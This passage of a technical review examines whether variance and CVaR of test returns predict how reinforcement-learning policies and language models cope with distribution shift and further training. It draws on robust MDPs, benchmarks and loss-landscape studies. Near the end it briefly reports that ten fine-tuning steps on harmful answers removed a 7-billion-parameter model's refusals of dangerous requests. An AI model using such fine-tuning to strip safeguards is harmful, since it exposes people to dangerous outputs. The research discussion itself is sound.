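The dual form is a mathematical identity, so the dispute is about whether real shifts meet its conditions. Its weights multiply existing probabilities, so, as Godbout and Durand note, they affect only events with a nonzero probability. Critics of tail measures emphasise that this leaves out anything that could never have happened in testing. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) report that their simulated robots' performance in some tasks fell under extreme changes to the physics. They suspect a related limit, that their CVaR training generated only trajectories that were plausible under the original physics.

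The protection also depends on what the tester varied. When returns don't vary between rollouts, as in the main analysis by Rahn and colleagues, CVaR equals the mean at every α and contains no information about shifts. The CVaR of their post-update returns covers a change in how often unlucky updates occur, but not a change in the robot's surroundings. A tester who wants to learn how a policy handles slippery ground has to include some in the tests. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new scoring rule that gives returns the old rule never gave.

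Small changes can compound over a long rollout and break the limit on the weights. If a shift makes each of 1,000 steps in some trajectory 1% more likely, the whole trajectory becomes about 21,000 times as likely, and no usable α allows for that. But the limit has to hold only for the returns, because the mean return depends on nothing else. Individual trajectories can become far more common as long as the frequencies of the different returns stay within the limit.

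For a policy like A, however, this makes the guarantee almost trivial. If A fails at most 40% of the time, its mean is at least 60, which follows from simple arithmetic without the theory. The dual form also gives no reason to expect failures to become four times as common rather than forty. A shift may also affect two policies differently. If one robot fails because of rare sensor faults and another because of rare patches of ice, a cold winter may multiply only the second robot's failures. Comparing both at the same α assumes that they face shifts of the same size.

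Even within the limit, a reweighting of trajectories may not match any possible change in the dynamics. Suppose that a slip on either crossing of the icy floor now makes the robot fall, and that the return is 0 for a fall and 100 otherwise. The chance of a fall is 0.19, and CVaR at α = 0.25 is 24. To lower the mean return to 24, the opponent needs a slip probability of 0.4 on the first crossing and 0.6 on the second. If the floor is equally slippery both times, the limit allows a slip probability of at most 0.4 on each crossing, and the mean falls only to 36.

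Grand-Clément shows that turning a reweighting of trajectories into changed dynamics generally requires transition probabilities that depend on the whole history, with constraints that link the changes across times and states. Chow and colleagues state their result for changes that depend only on the time and the current state, but their proof allows any reweighting of whole trajectories. For the narrower class of changes, CVaR is therefore a lower bound on the mean but not always the exact worst case.

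Policies that choose actions partly at random add another mismatch. Grand-Clément notes that the reweighting then also changes the probabilities of the policy's own actions. The opponent can make the policy's unlucky choices more frequent, which a change in the environment alone would not do.

These last mismatches make CVaR too pessimistic, so they do not break the guarantee. They can still distort a comparison, because CVaR may be too pessimistic by different amounts for different policies.

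Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that a guarantee about the worst shift also doesn't ensure better performance under other shifts. If deployment halves A's failures and leaves B's windfalls unchanged, A earns 95 on average and B earns 90. Someone who chose B for its tail would have given up an average of 5 for protection they didn't need.

### Covering rare shifts that training contained

The conditions are easiest to meet when the training data include rare examples of the dangerous shift. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, studies this case for models that predict a number. The data come from many environments, such as hospitals or city districts, and the model must work in new ones.

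CVaR anchor regression extends anchor regression, which penalizes the model's average error in each environment. A large average error suggests that conditions there have shifted in a way the model does not handle. Anchor regression squares these average errors, averages the squares over all environments, multiplies the result by a penalty γ and adds it to the objective. CVaR anchor regression averages the squares over only the worst share α of environments.

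One of Londschien's examples has two input variables. In 90% of environments the first variable shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second variable shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both variables (0.9 × 1² and 0.1 × 3²), so an average over all environments does not distinguish frequent small shifts from rare large ones. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ of at least 10 to cover the rare shifts. But this penalty also prepares the model for shifts of 3 in the first variable, three times its largest shift in the training data, which reduces accuracy in the common environments. With α = 0.1, the tail average can put all its weight on the rare 10% of environments, and γ = 1 is enough.

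Londschien proves that the method's objective equals the worst expected squared error over an exactly defined set of shifts. If α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment and γ is 1, the set contains every shift from training, the mirror image of each, and everything in between. A larger γ extends the set beyond the shifts in training, which no reweighting could do. This extension relies on shifts acting linearly on the variables.

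The method also separates shifts from noise. Applying CVaR directly to the total error in each environment can put extra weight on environments that are merely noisy, where more caution does not help. Similarly, a low return in a policy test may come from hard conditions or bad luck. Averaging returns within each test environment before taking CVaR across environments would reduce the effect of luck.

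Londschien trained models to predict the total amount paid for New York taxi trips, using about 6 million trips from July 2019 and treating 261 pickup zones as environments. The test data were about 200,000 trips from April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while the average error stayed similar. This happened with a linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear model. However, the comparison matches models by their average error in April, which could not have been known in July.

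The tail version does not always help. If the shifts are elliptical, so that large shifts follow the same pattern of directions as small ones, ordinary anchor regression with a larger penalty has the same expected error and less sampling error. Lowering α at a fixed γ also makes the fitted model depend more on the particular sample. In Londschien's three simulated examples, a smaller α reduced the error in samples of at least 1,000 observations, but in one example it could increase the error in smaller samples.

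## The case that both are weak proxies for safety

Sceptics of variance and CVaR worry about shifts that have not occurred in the training data, unlike the rare shifts in Londschien's examples, which all had. The strongest form of their argument is that a statistic of test returns contains no information about which changes in the world are plausible or how a policy would cope with them. On this view, anyone who fears a particular change should specify it, create it and test the policies against it.

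In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) make a milder version of this argument. Their survey covers methods that compare two distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. They write that variance, CVaR and entropic risk (an average that gives exponentially more weight to bad returns) "say little" about how uncertainty enters through the dynamics or which perturbations are plausible. In one of their examples, an engineer moves a policy from one robot arm to another with slightly different mechanics. The engineer cannot learn from the first arm's returns how the second arm differs.

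Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, note that robustness to one shift may not extend to other shifts or to combinations of shifts. If the ranking of policies changes with the shift, no single score for each policy can rank them correctly under every shift.

### A ledge where nobody slips

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by two routes. The short one runs beside a ledge for 20 steps and returns 100. A detour away from the ledge returns 90. The agent never slips in training, so each route's return is constant, and both routes have a variance of 0 and a left-tail probability of 0. At every α, CVaR is 100 for the ledge path and 90 for the detour, so the ledge path scores higher on both mean and CVaR.

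In deployment the floor is slightly wet. Each step beside the ledge now carries a 1% chance of a slip, which causes a fall and a return of 0. The agent completes the ledge path with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so it falls about 18% of the time. Its average return is about 82, well below the detour's 90. The two routes have the same average return when (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.9, which gives a slip rate p of about 0.5% per step.

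No reweighting of the training outcomes reveals this danger, because the fall had a probability of zero in training.

The example also works when the policies have equal means, which is the condition under which supporters of low spread compare them. If harmless delays make the detour return 95 or 105 with equal probability, both routes average 100 in training. The ledge path has lower variance (0 against 25) and higher CVaR at α = 0.1 (100 against 95), so it ranks first on both criteria, but it is worse by 18 on the wet floor.

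*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) uses a similar task, a grid with a cliff along one edge, in which the weather determines how often the agent slips. In clear weather, the short path is comparatively safe. In icy weather, the agent is more likely to slip at six cells near the cliff, so the detour is often better.

### Making the fall visible

Defenders of spread and tail measures can reply that the tester should disturb the policy before measuring it. Suppose the tester makes the agent slip on 0.1% of its steps beside the ledge, a tenth of the rate on the wet floor. The ledge path then fails in about 2% of rollouts but still averages 98, so it still beats the detour on mean return. But its CVaR at α = 0.1 falls to 80, below the detour's 90. Any slip rate above about 0.05% reverses the ranking at this α, although the tester must run enough rollouts to see the falls. CVaR can therefore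 be useful as a warning even if the tester badly underestimates how often the agent will slip.

Experiments on cliff grids support this reply. In *Beyond Expectations* (2024), the agent sometimes moved in a random direction instead of the chosen one. A policy trained to maximise mean return fell more often than one trained with a risk-averse criterion. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), each move had a 10% chance of being random. A planner using entropic risk walked along the cliff when set to seek risk and went around when set to avoid it.

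Randomness in the policy itself may have the same effect. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) trained policies on a deterministic cliff grid, where the shortest path is optimal at every α. The policy trained with CVaR at α = 0.25 still took a longer path, probably because it chose its actions partly at random and so sometimes stepped off the cliff during training.

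Changes to a policy's parameters can also reveal the ledge. If an update alters the network's choice of action there, the agent may walk over the edge, and the fall counts towards the post-update spread. Rahn and colleagues found failures of this kind in their walking robots. But the method works only if the network slightly prefers one action over another. If it prefers the step forward by a wide margin, small updates never change the action and the post-update spread stays at zero, even though the wet floor is just as dangerous.

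Random actions avoid that problem, but they can imitate only hazards that the agent's own actions could cause. They would not reveal that a ledge would crumble under a heavier robot. Anyone who makes this reply also concedes part of the sceptics' point, since a tester who adds slips or random actions has already chosen a shift to test.

### Equal in testing, different in use

A second argument comes from underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al.) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the models may differ greatly on data from other sources.

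One example is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β or D separately. With β = 1.2 and D = 1, infections grow by about 0.2 per day, and about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak. With β = 0.25 and D = 20, early growth is the same, but about 48% is infected at the peak. No statistic of the early fit can show which forecast is right.

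Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones. The size of the effect depended on the type of alteration, and for brightened photographs the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

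The problem persists in recent models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with six different seeds. The error rates of the six versions differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The version with the lowest error on the first collection had the highest on the second. A larger and more varied training set reduced but did not remove the seed's effect on accuracy gaps between groups of speakers.

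Both studies compared models by average accuracy, so the models might still have differed on a tail measure. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, rule this out for a small simulated taxi that must carry passengers without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to copy an expert policy, then examined each network on a five-job task with a model checker, which calculates the exact probability of every outcome. Eighty-two networks always finished the task and behaved identically. Gross and colleagues then tested five of these on a longer task.

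| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives each policy's probability of finishing all the jobs. An optimal policy always finished even ten jobs, so the longer tasks were feasible. Policies that behave identically have the same distribution of returns, so the mean, variance and CVaR of ordinary rollouts cannot distinguish between them. Yet at seven jobs, policy 2 always succeeds and policies 1 and 3 always fail.

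Post-update spread might have separated the five, because their networks differ internally, but Gross and colleagues did not measure it. Their result is therefore evidence against rollout spread and the CVaR of ordinary returns, but it does not show whether post-update spread would have helped.

### Stating the possible worlds

Robust Markov decision processes replace a statistic of returns with an explicit list of possible worlds. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In the robust version, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the designer starts from one set of transition probabilities, P₀, and specifies a set U of alternatives within some distance of it. A policy's score is its mean return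 in the worst of these worlds:

robust value of a policy = the lowest mean return over all P in U

The designer then looks for the policy with the highest robust value. To keep the calculation manageable, most methods let an imaginary opponent choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. The value Q of taking action a in state s then follows from the values V of the possible next states s′:

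Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (the lowest expected V(s′) over all P in U)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The opponent makes this choice at every step, as in the step-by-step versions of CVaR that Chow and colleagues consider very conservative.

Unlike a reweighting of returns, U can include events that never happened in training. Whether it does depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose the detour around the ledge takes 30 steps and stays ten cells from the edge, and that a fall on either route gives a return of 0. Four ways of stating the set give the following worst means:

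| Worlds in the set | Ledge path | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite chi-squared distance from training | 100 | 90 | Ledge |
| Total variation distance up to 0.01 per step | 82 | 67 | Ledge |
| Transport distance up to 0.01 cells per step | 82 | about 87 | Detour |
| Slip rate up to 1% beside the ledge only | 82 | 90 | Detour |

*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) uses a cliff grid that normally has no randomness. The paper lowers the probability of the intended move from 100% to 90% before building a set of alternatives around the grid. Without this change, an accidental fall would stay impossible in every alternative, because chi-squared distance only allows changes to the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible.

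Total variation distance measures how much probability moves but not how far. The opponent can therefore send 1% of the probability over the edge at each step, even from ten cells away, and the longer detour gives it more chances to do so. Transport distance, the subject of the survey by Zhu and colleagues, multiplies the amount of probability by the distance it moves. Under a limit of 0.01 cells, the opponent can create a 1% chance of a fall from a cell next to the edge, but only a 0.1% chance from ten cells away. This matches the intuition that the detour is safer, but only because the designer chose a distance that reflects where the hazard is.

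The choice of distance also affects how much data the algorithm needs. Chi and colleagues report that with total variation distance, learning a robust policy from a simulator takes no more samples than learning an ordinary one, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. With chi-squared distance, it can take many more.

### Random worlds and stress tests

Domain randomisation is a simpler alternative. The designer picks a range for each physical property, such as friction or mass, and the simulator draws new values from these ranges for every training episode. Training usually maximises the average return over all the draws, so the choice of range can determine which policy is selected. If the slip rate beside the ledge is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1%, the ledge path averages 90.6, slightly more than the detour. If the range extends to 2%, the ledge path's average drops to 82, which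 is lower than the detour's.

Stress tests apply the stated changes to trained models. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: comparing results between subgroups of the ordinary test data, measuring average performance on deliberately altered data, and changing a single input to check whether the output changes as it should. Policies can be tested by altering one part of the environment at a time. In one grid world, Wibowo and colleagues moved the agent's starting position, set stationary obstacles in motion and shifted the agent's view by one cell. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024), Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues call for tests under shift because earlier recommendations for measuring reliability did not assume that an agent would meet unfamiliar observations.

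*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains an early test of this kind. An agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which is one cell higher or lower in the test than in training. The paper describes two kinds of policy that could succeed. One senses the lava and steers around it, and the other follows the safest path without sensing the lava. A CVaR criterion could favour the safest path if training included some random moves. It would not favour the ability to sense lava in a new place, because that ability does not improve returns while the bridge stays put.

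### What RobustRLlib measured

Chen and colleagues compared many of these methods under the same conditions. Their library contains 17 algorithms designed for robustness or safety and 6 standard ones, and their tests cover 273 altered conditions. The main comparison used 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms in 220 conditions, with five training seeds per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. The tasks included walking, handling objects, navigation and driving. A score of 0 usually represented the level of a random policy, and 100 represented the level of an expert or another reference, but scores could fall outside this range.

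Robust algorithms scored higher on average, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the most severe. For the walking robots, a mild shift changed gravity by 10% and a severe one by 40%. Some of this lead came from the ordinary algorithms that the robust ones were built on. Robust methods that learned by interacting with the simulator scored 5.5 to 6.6 points higher on average than the algorithms they were built on. Those that learned from a fixed set of data scored from 0.1 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

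The type of shift an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would outperform others. In tests on a one-legged hopper, domain randomisation performed best under changed dynamics, which it was designed for, but also under delays. An algorithm designed to resist corrupted observations performed best against them and also against corrupted actions. Chen and colleagues caution that these rankings depend on the robot and the disturbances tested.

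Combined shifts lowered scores more than any single shift did. Chen and colleagues applied several shifts at once to their strongest algorithm of each type, one trained by interaction and one trained on fixed data, and both fell below half their normal scores. On the hopper, delays alone cut the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot falls when its corrections come late. In an object-pushing task, moving the goal cut the score by about a quarter.

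The benchmark also showed that any statistic of returns can miss a hazard that the return doesn't measure. Two policies for a robot arm each opened a drawer in 99.6% of episodes under altered conditions, so each succeeded in 96% of its worst tenth of episodes. But one kept the strain on its joints within a set budget in 84% of episodes, and the other never did. The measure of success did not include joint strain, so neither its variance nor its CVaR could show the difference.

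These results support testing each shift separately. They do not settle whether variance and CVaR are weak proxies for safety, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether the spread or tail of a policy's scores in ordinary tests predicted its score after a shift.

### Someone must choose the set

Every method that specifies the shift in advance depends on the judgment of the person who specifies it. Zhu and colleagues point out that in a robust decision process, the distance measure determines which changes count as nearby, and the radius determines how pessimistic the policy becomes. Neither can be chosen from training data if the feared event has never happened.

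Published ranges differ widely. Chen and colleagues based their combined tests on two earlier robotics projects. In the hopper test, the masses of the robot's parts vary between 0.81 and 1.17 times their normal values, while in the pushing-arm test they vary between 0.03 and 32 times. The robots and tasks are different, but these figures would give a designer with a new robot little guidance.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Chen and colleagues tested a robot controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Blurring the images cut the robot's performance to a third of normal, while changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

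A stated set of shifts gives no protection against a hazard that nobody thought to include. Spread and tail measures have one advantage here, because a tester can calculate them from test results without knowing what caused those results. If a few rollouts failed because of an unanticipated fault, CVaR would reflect those failures, while a list of named shifts might omit the fault.

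## Does low spread protect against further training?

Post-update spread should be most useful when the shift comes from further training on the same task, because a tester can sample the updates by running the training algorithm, whereas a hazard that nobody has foreseen cannot be sampled. A direct test would take policies with equal mean returns but different spreads, train them all for longer and compare the results. The closest experiments in reinforcement learning use post-update returns to steer training, or examine how spread differs between related policies.

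### Rejecting updates that worsen the tail

Rahn and colleagues built a filter around TD3 that decides whether to keep each update. Starting from a trained policy, it repeats four steps:

1. Apply N independent single updates to the current policy, run each resulting policy once, and compute the CVaR of the N returns at α = 0.1.
2. Draw a new batch of data and compute a proposed update.
3. Apply N single updates to the proposed policy and compute the CVaR of those returns in the same way.
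4. Keep the proposed policy if its CVaR is at least (1 − δ) times the current policy's. Otherwise, restore the networks and the stored experience to their earlier state.

The filter thus evaluates what could happen one update after a proposed policy, rather than the policy's own return. The tolerance δ allows small drops in CVaR, which can accumulate because each proposed policy is compared with the last accepted one. With δ = 0.05, for example, 40 accepted updates could in principle reduce CVaR to 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of its starting value.

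Rahn and colleagues wanted to lower the left-tail probability (LTP), but a filter based on LTP could have accepted policies that always perform badly. They compared CVaR rankings of policies at several risk levels. At α = 0.01, only policies with both high returns and low LTP ranked well, while at α = 1 the ranking did not account for LTP. In their experiments, α = 0.1 gave the best balance between robustness and performance.

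The test of the filter used at least 10 TD3 policies for each of the four Brax robots, with five independent runs from each policy. After 40 gradient steps, LTP had fallen further with the filter than with plain TD3, averaged over the robots. This shows that an engineer who keeps measuring the tail can steer a policy towards a quieter neighbourhood, but not that the policy will stay there once the measuring stops. Forty steps is also a tiny fraction of a full TD3 run, which makes about a million updates in the same study. The filter needs up to 2N extra rollouts for every proposed update, so using it for longer would take a lot of computation.

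### Training for a narrower spread

Jabs and colleagues used the same filter with PPO for full training runs of 60 million time steps, and compared it with cheaper methods. One of these replaces PPO's critic with a distributional critic, which predicts 51 quantiles of the return instead of a single average. Two further versions also subtract a penalty from the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

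new advantage = advantage − w × kurtosis of the predicted returns

The other version uses skewness instead of kurtosis, and w sets how strong the penalty is. The table shows the spread of the resulting policies after the update, averaged over 10 seeds.

| Task | PPO | PPO with CVaR filter | Distributional critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 105.5 | 89.1 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 98.2 |
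| HalfCheetah | 264.6 | 369.7 | 312.8 | 413.2 | 287.6 |
| Hopper | 234.3 | 207.1 | 233.9 | 57.8 | 142.3 |
| Walker2d | 799.4 | 643.3 | 1,246.2 | 196.1 | 226.8 |

The CVaR filter reduced spread by 12% to 20% on three robots but increased it by 40% on halfcheetah. The filter may still have worked on halfcheetah, because it protects the lower tail without penalizing unusually good returns, which also increase spread. Jabs and colleagues report only the standard deviation, so their table doesn't show whether the increase came from good or bad returns.

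Predicting the distribution of returns without a penalty did not stabilise walker2d, where the spread rose from 799 to 1,246. On halfcheetah, plain PPO had the lowest spread of all five methods.

Jabs and colleagues attribute the exception to halfcheetah's critic, whose values correlate more strongly with returns than those of the other robots' critics. To measure this, they took the final PPO policy for each robot, applied single updates from 10,000 different batches, and correlated the critic's values after each update with the returns after that update. But their hypothesis predicts erratic training where the variance of the critic's values does not rise and fall with the variance of the returns across many post-update distributions, which these correlations do not measure. If the critic's values changed in exact proportion to the returns but by only a hundredth as much, the correlation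 would be 1, although the critic's variance would be 10,000 times too small. The measured correlations are therefore consistent with the explanation but do not test it, and the contrast between strong and weak critics depends on a single robot.

These spreads also describe only single updates made after training ended. Jabs and colleagues did not continue training to see whether the policies with less spread held up better.

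### Does a quiet neighbourhood last?

Rahn and colleagues looked at larger distances by mixing the parameters of two policies:

θ = a · θ₁ + (1 − a) · θ₂, with a running from 0 to 1

For each Brax robot, they sampled 500 pairs of TD3 policies from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs. They created 100 intermediate policies for each pair, added small random noise to their parameters and estimated each one's mean return. They counted a collapse wherever this mean fell below 10% of the lower of the pair's two returns. Collapses were rare between policies from the same run and much more common between policies from different runs. A smaller experiment on four Atari games, with at least 20 pairs of each kind per game, gave a similar result.

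This suggests that a training run stays within one connected region of good policies, even over hundreds of thousands of updates. Spread still varies within that region. Rahn and colleagues picked out 12 pairs of checkpoints with similar mean returns but substantially different post-update spreads. The checkpoints in each pair came from the same run, at least 100,000 training steps apart. A low spread at one checkpoint may therefore not persist to a later one. Because the pairs were chosen for their differences, they do not show how often this happens.

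Training also did not follow the straight line between two policies. The line shows that an unstable policy can change into a stable one without collapsing on the way, but not that ordinary training will take that route.

Copying a policy into a new network can change its stability too. Rahn and colleagues used behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce a teacher's actions. For each robot, they took five policies from each of 10 TD3 runs as teachers. They trained a new network on each teacher for a million gradient steps, saving 10 copies of the network during training. They measured how closely the copies' post-update statistics followed those of their teachers.

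| Task | Correlation of LTP | Correlation of mean return |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| Ant | 0.763 | 0.994 |
| Hopper | 0.449 | 0.753 |
| Walker2d | 0.218 | 0.973 |

On walker2d, the teacher's mean return almost determined the copy's, but the teacher's LTP accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the copy's LTP (0.218² ≈ 0.05). On halfcheetah, it accounted for about 95%. On average, the copies were no more stable than their teachers.

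The tests gave the teachers TD3 updates but gave the copies updates that brought their actions closer to the teacher's. The weak correlation on walker2d could therefore come from the copies' new parameters, the different kind of update, or both. Whatever the cause, an engineer who selects a policy for low LTP and then copies it into another network needs to measure LTP again on the copy.

### One update and many

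Even an exact measurement of post-update spread may say little about a thousand updates. Each update can be split into a part that all updates share, m, and a random part, ξ, that depends on the batch:

update = m + ξ

Suppose the random part has length 10 and the common part has length 1. Independent random steps partly cancel, so after k updates they have typically moved the policy a distance of 10√k. Steps in the same direction do not cancel, and they move it a distance of k. (This assumes that neither part changes as training proceeds, which is only roughly true.)

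| Updates | Distance from random parts | Distance from common parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A test with single updates mostly explores the random directions, although the common direction determines where the policy ends up. On a smooth landscape, the common part of the update shifts every return in the sample by the same amount, so it barely affects post-update spread. It also has little effect on LTP, because the mode shifts with the returns. It does affect CVaR, which is an advantage of the filter used by Rahn and colleagues. A steady decline in returns lowers the CVaR of each successive policy, even if the spread never changes.

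The difference between the two kinds of movement is larger still when damage grows with the square of distance. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, derive such a rule for neural networks that have finished training on one task and then learn another. At the end of training, the slope of the original loss (the error that training minimises) is close to zero, so what matters is how sharply the loss curves upwards:

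increase in loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of movement)

By this formula, if the curvature is the same, 100 steps of equal length in random directions do about 100 times the damage of one step, while 100 steps in a single direction do 10,000 times the damage.

When training continues on the same task, the common part of the updates should usually improve the policy. A new objective changes the common direction to one that the test updates never sampled, where the curvature may be far higher. A policy could therefore have a very low post-update spread under its old reward and still fail quickly when an engineer starts training it for speed instead of stability.

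The formula is only a local approximation, so it may not hold for walking robots, whose return landscapes are jagged. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured loss of 60-million-parameter language models after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). The formula usually overestimated the loss, and the error grew with the size of the fine-tuning steps.

### Policies that must learn a new task

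*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on changing objectives in reinforcement learning. It compares PPO and several of its variants with two evolutionary methods, which make random changes to a network's parameters and favour those that improve performance. Each algorithm trained policies through sequences of 20 tasks, or back and forth between two tasks, without being told when the task changed. Task changes included altered physics, shifted observations and reversed actions.

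One of these, evolution strategies, runs many noisy copies of a single network and moves the network towards the copies with the highest returns, so it directly maximises the average return of a policy's neighbours. The other, a genetic algorithm, keeps a varied collection of the best networks and alters them.

Nisioti and colleagues measured how far they could move a policy's parameters in random directions before half of the altered policies failed the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated the largest changes, larger than those trained with PPO in every setting examined. In 8 of 18 settings, evolution strategies also balanced learning new tasks and remembering old ones significantly better than every PPO-based method. No PPO-based method had a corresponding lead in any setting.

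PPO moves along gradients, so random directions may not be a fair test of it. Nisioti and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement along the updates that each algorithm actually made. PPO's neighbourhood was just as narrow along these updates. Only one variant, which periodically resets inactive neurons, had a wider neighbourhood along its own updates, by a factor of about two.

The results support the idea that a tolerant neighbourhood helps with later training, provided that it contains solutions to the next task, which even a wide neighbourhood may lack. The share of nearby policies that solved both the current task and the next one predicted the balance between learning and remembering. A tester can measure this share only if the next task is already known.

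Low spread can protect an old skill, but it can also prevent an algorithm from learning a new one. When the actions were reversed in two simple control tasks, a two-link pendulum and a car that must climb a hill, evolution strategies learned only one of the two arrangements. At the switch, all the noisy copies earned almost the same return, so the algorithm had no signal for which way to move. The genetic algorithm, with its more varied collection, learned both arrangements but forgot more than evolution strategies in every setting.

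Halfcheetah was again an exception. PPO-based methods reached higher returns there than either evolutionary method, even without a change of task. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that Halfcheetah's good solutions are narrow peaks, which evolution strategies smooth over. They also compare algorithms that differ in many ways, rather than low-spread and high-spread policies from the same algorithm.

### Random noise and fine-tuning in language models

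Researchers have studied a similar question more extensively in language models. In pretraining, these models learn to predict text from a very large collection, and developers then fine-tune them for particular uses. Researchers usually measure sensitivity by adding random noise to the parameters and recording how much performance drops. Fine-tuning involves many updates towards a new objective, so it is a demanding test of this measure's value.

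*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, saved at different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was 2% to 3% worse on several benchmarks.

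To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The damage to text prediction from noise of a fixed size rose steadily with the amount of pretraining, and so did the damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The models that noise damaged more were thus also the ones that fine-tuning damaged more. But because both kinds of damage increased with pretraining, this pattern does not show that noise could distinguish between equally good models. Springer and colleagues also did not see the decline after fine-tuning in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

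Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, partly separated sensitivity from the amount of pretraining. For two of the models they studied, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. More data alone therefore does not explain the change. The falling learning rate might still have caused the rise in sensitivity and the extra damage independently, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

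They also found that, in four models with a billion parameters each, larger fine-tuning steps damaged general abilities more than smaller ones, even when both reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. A score measured before fine-tuning cannot capture this difference, because it is the same whichever step size is used.

Watts and colleagues made the comparison closest to choosing between policies with equal means. They pretrained some models with a standard optimiser and others with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Among 60-million-parameter models with the same pretraining loss, those trained with the sharpness-aware method forgot less after fine-tuning and withstood random noise better.

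Watts and colleagues then trained OLMo-2-1B on another 50 billion tokens with each method. The sharpness-aware version scored lower before fine-tuning, 42.9 against 43.2, but lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. Sharpness-aware training did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music data. Because the experiment varied the training method, it gives stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of existing checkpoints. However, it does not show that a developer could pick the better of two finished models by adding noise to both.

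Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (127 million parameters) to predict text well while random noise disturbed its parameters. After fine-tuning, this model lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with a standard optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation or dropout. This is the most direct evidence that tolerance to random noise can carry over to fine-tuning, although it comes from one small model.

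### Directions that random noise misses

Chen and colleagues also measured how quickly a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, loses its abilities as its weights move in different directions. In random directions, its benchmark scores hardly changed until the noise became quite large. In the worst direction they could find, all its abilities collapsed almost at once. Fine-tuning lay between these extremes. A further-trained version released by the model's developers had moved in a direction about as harmless as random noise, while fine-tuning on a different kind of data was more harmful. Ten steps of fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers destroyed the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests but left its other abilities intact.

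A model can tolerate much more random noise than deliberate change because it has so many parameters. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters moves the model a total distance of about σ√d, but only about σ along any given direction. With σ = 0.003 and 7 billion parameters, the model moves about 250 in total but only about 0.003 along a given direction. If performance drops steeply along only a few directions, random noise barely affects it.

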